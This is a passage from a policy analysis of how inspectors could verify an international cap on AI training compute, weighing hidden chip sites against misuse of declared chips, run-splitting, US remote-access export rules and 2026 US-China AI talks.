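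An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set a precedent for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though it required developers only to report training runs above that size and did not ban them. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the state would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. A single hidden site that large would be close to the size range in which analysts can recognise data centres from satellite images. The state could split the work across seven sites of about 5,000 chips, each using 7 megawatts or less, but it would then have to hide all seven. On its declared chips, the same run would take about 3 per cent of the available time, which could fall within the error in compute accounting. Misusing declared chips is therefore probably easier than diverting chips to hidden sites, though inspectors couldn't ignore diversion.

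A 10²⁷ FLOP training run takes about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts to finish in 90 days. To do this at hidden sites, the state would have to hide a third of all its AI chips, including many that private companies were using, and supply them with as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces. If it used declared chips instead, it would already have the buildings and power, and a chip count would show nothing wrong. At this scale, checks on how declared chips are used should clearly come first, and they wouldn't have to be very precise. If they accounted for all but 5 per cent of the computing, a run confined to the remainder would take 19 months.

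Long runs also give inspectors more chances. Suppose each day of a prohibited run carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery. The risk over *d* days is

1 − 0.99ᵈ

which is about 3 per cent for a three-day run, 44 per cent for a 58-day run and 95 per cent for a 290-day run. With a high limit, a cheat has to choose between a small share of chips, which means a long wait, and a large share that is easier to notice. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cheat can have a small share and a short run.

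These results depend on the size of the state's stock. A state with 100,000 chips would need ten times the share for the same run, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about a third of its chips. For that state, 10²⁶ is already a high limit. The table also assumes that the chips work together efficiently, which is harder when they are spread over several sites.

The answer may change over the life of an agreement, because a fixed limit on training compute becomes less protective. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND economic model in which the cost of reproducing an AI ability falls after someone first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then find the ability worth acquiring. To keep blocking the same ability, governments would have to lower the limit. If the computing needed for it halved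 every year, for example, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in less than seven years. An agreement that could at first concentrate on misuse of declared chips would then also need a very thorough search for hidden ones.

Daley adds that more computing during inference can give a reasoning model new abilities without a new training run. Neither a better chip count nor a better training detector would catch that, so inspectors would need rules and checks for inference as well.

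### The weakest check

An agreement works only if it meets all four of Baker and colleagues' conditions, and a cheater who knows how good each check is will try to evade the weakest one.

For example, inspectors might have a 95 per cent chance of finding a hidden site large enough for a prohibited run, but only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the same run on declared chips. A cheat would use declared chips and escape detection 70 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of finding a hidden site to 99 per cent would make no difference. If the inspectors instead moved some effort from hidden sites to declared chips, so that they had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a run on either route, they would double their chance of catching the cheat.

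Conversely, excellent monitoring of declared chips would push a cheat towards hidden ones, much as Iraq built its largest enrichment programme in undeclared plants. This is the best argument against giving all the priority to either tracking where chips are or monitoring how they are used.

It does not follow that governments should spend the same on both. One reason is that the routes have different costs. A cheat's expected gain from a route is roughly

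(1 − p) × G − p × L − c

where *p* is the chance of detection, *G* is the value of the forbidden model, *L* is the loss if inspectors detect the run, and *c* is the cost of using that route. Suppose *G* and *L* are both 100. Building and staffing a hidden site costs 50, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, so the expected gain is 70 − 30 − 50 = −10. Misusing declared chips costs only 10, and inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, so the expected gain is 60 − 40 − 10 = 10. The cheat would choose misuse even though inspectors are more likely to catch it. Inspectors should therefore add effort where cheating pays best, which may not be where detection is least likely.

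Overlapping checks also raise the chance of detection on a single route. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, of which three are technical (security features in the chips, devices on the network cables, and sensors such as power meters) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance alone, though much of the technology has yet to be built or tested. If three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

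Some layers of verification cover several evasion routes. A power meter in a declared data centre gives no evidence about a warehouse elsewhere, but an employee or an intelligence agency might know about either. Governments unsure which failure to expect could therefore start with informants and intelligence. This is a weak starting point against a state, though, because Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as poor at exposing secret government projects.

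Another problem with the weakest-check argument is that critics can use it to reject any agreement, since somebody can always describe a route that inspectors might miss. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments had to judge how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive inspection.

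Daley expects the same dispute over AI training limits. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run must be before inspectors are expected to detect it, how quickly they must do so, and with what probability. He suggests agreeing in advance on which threats to test against, and having a panel that both sides trust publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty but not the methods of evasion.

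He also warns that improving one part of verification can make another worse. Better analysis of chip data can reveal more about a laboratory's schedule or a state's military plans, so the inspected side may restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Very intrusive monitoring of how declared chips are used could also give owners an innocent reason to keep chips off the register, which might make the chip count less accurate.

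### Splitting one violation

A cheating state can also use both routes for the same run. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors could miss up to 5,000 hidden chips as well as unreported work equal to that of 5,000 declared chips. In a year, each group could perform about 6.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the limit, but together they could perform about 1.26×10²⁶ FLOP, which is above it. Inspectors who examined each route separately would wrongly conclude that a banned run was impossible.

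Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin of half the forbidden total on each route, so inspectors would have to detect any group of more than about 4,000 chips on either one. If a cheat could split the work among more routes or parties, each check would need a larger margin. With four equal parts, for example, inspectors would have to look for a quarter of the total in each place.

Governments could instead build a safety margin into the training limit. If inspectors can only detect a full 10²⁶ FLOP on each route, a run split between the two routes could reach almost 2×10²⁶ FLOP undetected. The agreement would still protect people if models became dangerous only above that size, so governments would have to set the ban at half the size they were worried about. A lower limit would also prohibit more harmless training, while more sensitive checks would usually raise more false alarms.

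The lowest limits need the largest margins. Having the chips record their own work is the most precise check, but it is also one of the hardest to trust.

Splitting a run between hidden and declared chips can make detection more likely, because it exposes the run to both checks and adds a second group of people who know about it. Suppose inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the whole run on one route. If they still have a 30 per cent chance of detecting each half, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If the chance for each half drops to 10 per cent, the combined chance is only 19 per cent. Splitting therefore works best against a check that catches almost everything above a certain size and almost nothing below it. Inspectors can discourage it by varying how closely they look and by investigating some small discrepancies at random.

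The two parts also have to exchange data if they are training one model. Some of that data would pass through the declared data centre's external connections, which inspectors might be recording.

A training run divided between companies or countries is harder to deal with. Daley treats a secret cluster as a problem of detection, but a divided run as one of accounting and attribution. Each company's report might be accurate and each share below the limit. Inspectors would have to establish that the shares belonged to one run, and the agreement would have to specify who had broken the rule.

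### Rented chips and the Commerce Department's rule

American export controls give the best current evidence of how cheats switch between the two routes. For years the controls mostly restricted where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use it over the internet. An inspector would find the chip where the seller sent it. Whether the rental breaks a rule depends on who is using the chip and how.

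The United States has started to regulate this directly. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a January 2026 policy on licences to export certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Exporters could get case-by-case review only if they met conditions including customer checks and safeguards against remote access.

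The larger change came in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under US export law, a sender who is aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowing it.

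The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as aligning the controls on remote access more closely with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The rule also requires a licence if the owner of chips already exported starts supplying a significant amount of computing to one of these companies. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get one.

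The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 times 16), so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

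At 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second each, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A customer who stayed just under the threshold could therefore exceed the draft treaty's limit but could not train a model large enough to fall under the old American reporting rule. The threshold is reasonable for a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but it would be too loose to enforce a limit like the draft treaty's.

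The rule regulates use only to a limited extent. Its requirements depend on who the customer is and how much computing the customer gets, and are mostly the same for training and inference. The main exception is that commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, do not need a licence. An operator relying on that exception has to know what its customer is running, so the problem of telling workloads apart arises here too.

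Enforcement relies heavily on due diligence by data centres, chip factories and exporters, which have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. An honest operator can do much of this from contracts and bills, without sensors on the chips, but a dishonest one could conceal the real customer. A location check or an on-site count would not reveal this because all the chips would be present. American officials would then need the same evidence about how the chips were used that treaty inspectors would.

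Splitting is a problem here as well. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and work as a unified whole, so a customer's access at separate, unlinked providers appears not to count together. Rahman and Tajdari discuss a similar case, where a developer divides a training run between cloud companies to stay under a reporting limit. They cite Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators can detect this, but only if each cloud company can reliably recognise training on its own machines.

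The bureau still worries about location, and the same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of the risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so the bureau has good reason to watch for diversion as well as prohibited training on declared chips.

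Export controls are only partial evidence about a treaty. They try to keep computing away from particular companies, while a treaty would limit what its own members did with chips they were entitled to own. The bureau also has no resident inspectors in foreign data centres. Still, the rule is an example of a government extending its controls from shipments to remote use because it believed that companies could use remote access to get round the limits on shipments. It is too early to know whether the change works. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to question the threshold and how it combines sites. The firm also thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier remote access was legal are open to dispute.

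### What governments and researchers proposed in late 2026

Talks between the United States and China have so far avoided both problems. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal excluded chip export controls, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted. By 23 November, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the two governments were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents. An emergency channel can work without a chip register or workload monitoring because each side decides what to report.

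In late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make major decisions on the military use of AI. Neither side has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Counting chips or detecting large training runs would not verify a promise about use, because inspectors would have to know how a military command made a particular decision. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

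Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres. They conclude that governments could verify rules on AI development and deployment there within a few years with a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and have the parties build a jointly verified data centre that could check results without exposing private data. Both measures would mainly help inspectors detect misuse.

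Recent legal and policy proposals also concentrate on what developers do. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other country can check. They group verification methods into oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and conclude that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) propose that developing and deploying advanced AI be subject to legal constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

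Auditors can check the developers and data centres they know about, so these proposals are a sensible way to start. Without a register of chips, the proposals would be less reliable between rival states, because an accurate audit of every known developer would not rule out a hidden cluster. Creating a register would be politically difficult while the United States and China dispute export controls, since China would have to list its smuggled chips and the United States would have to decide whether to let their owners keep them.
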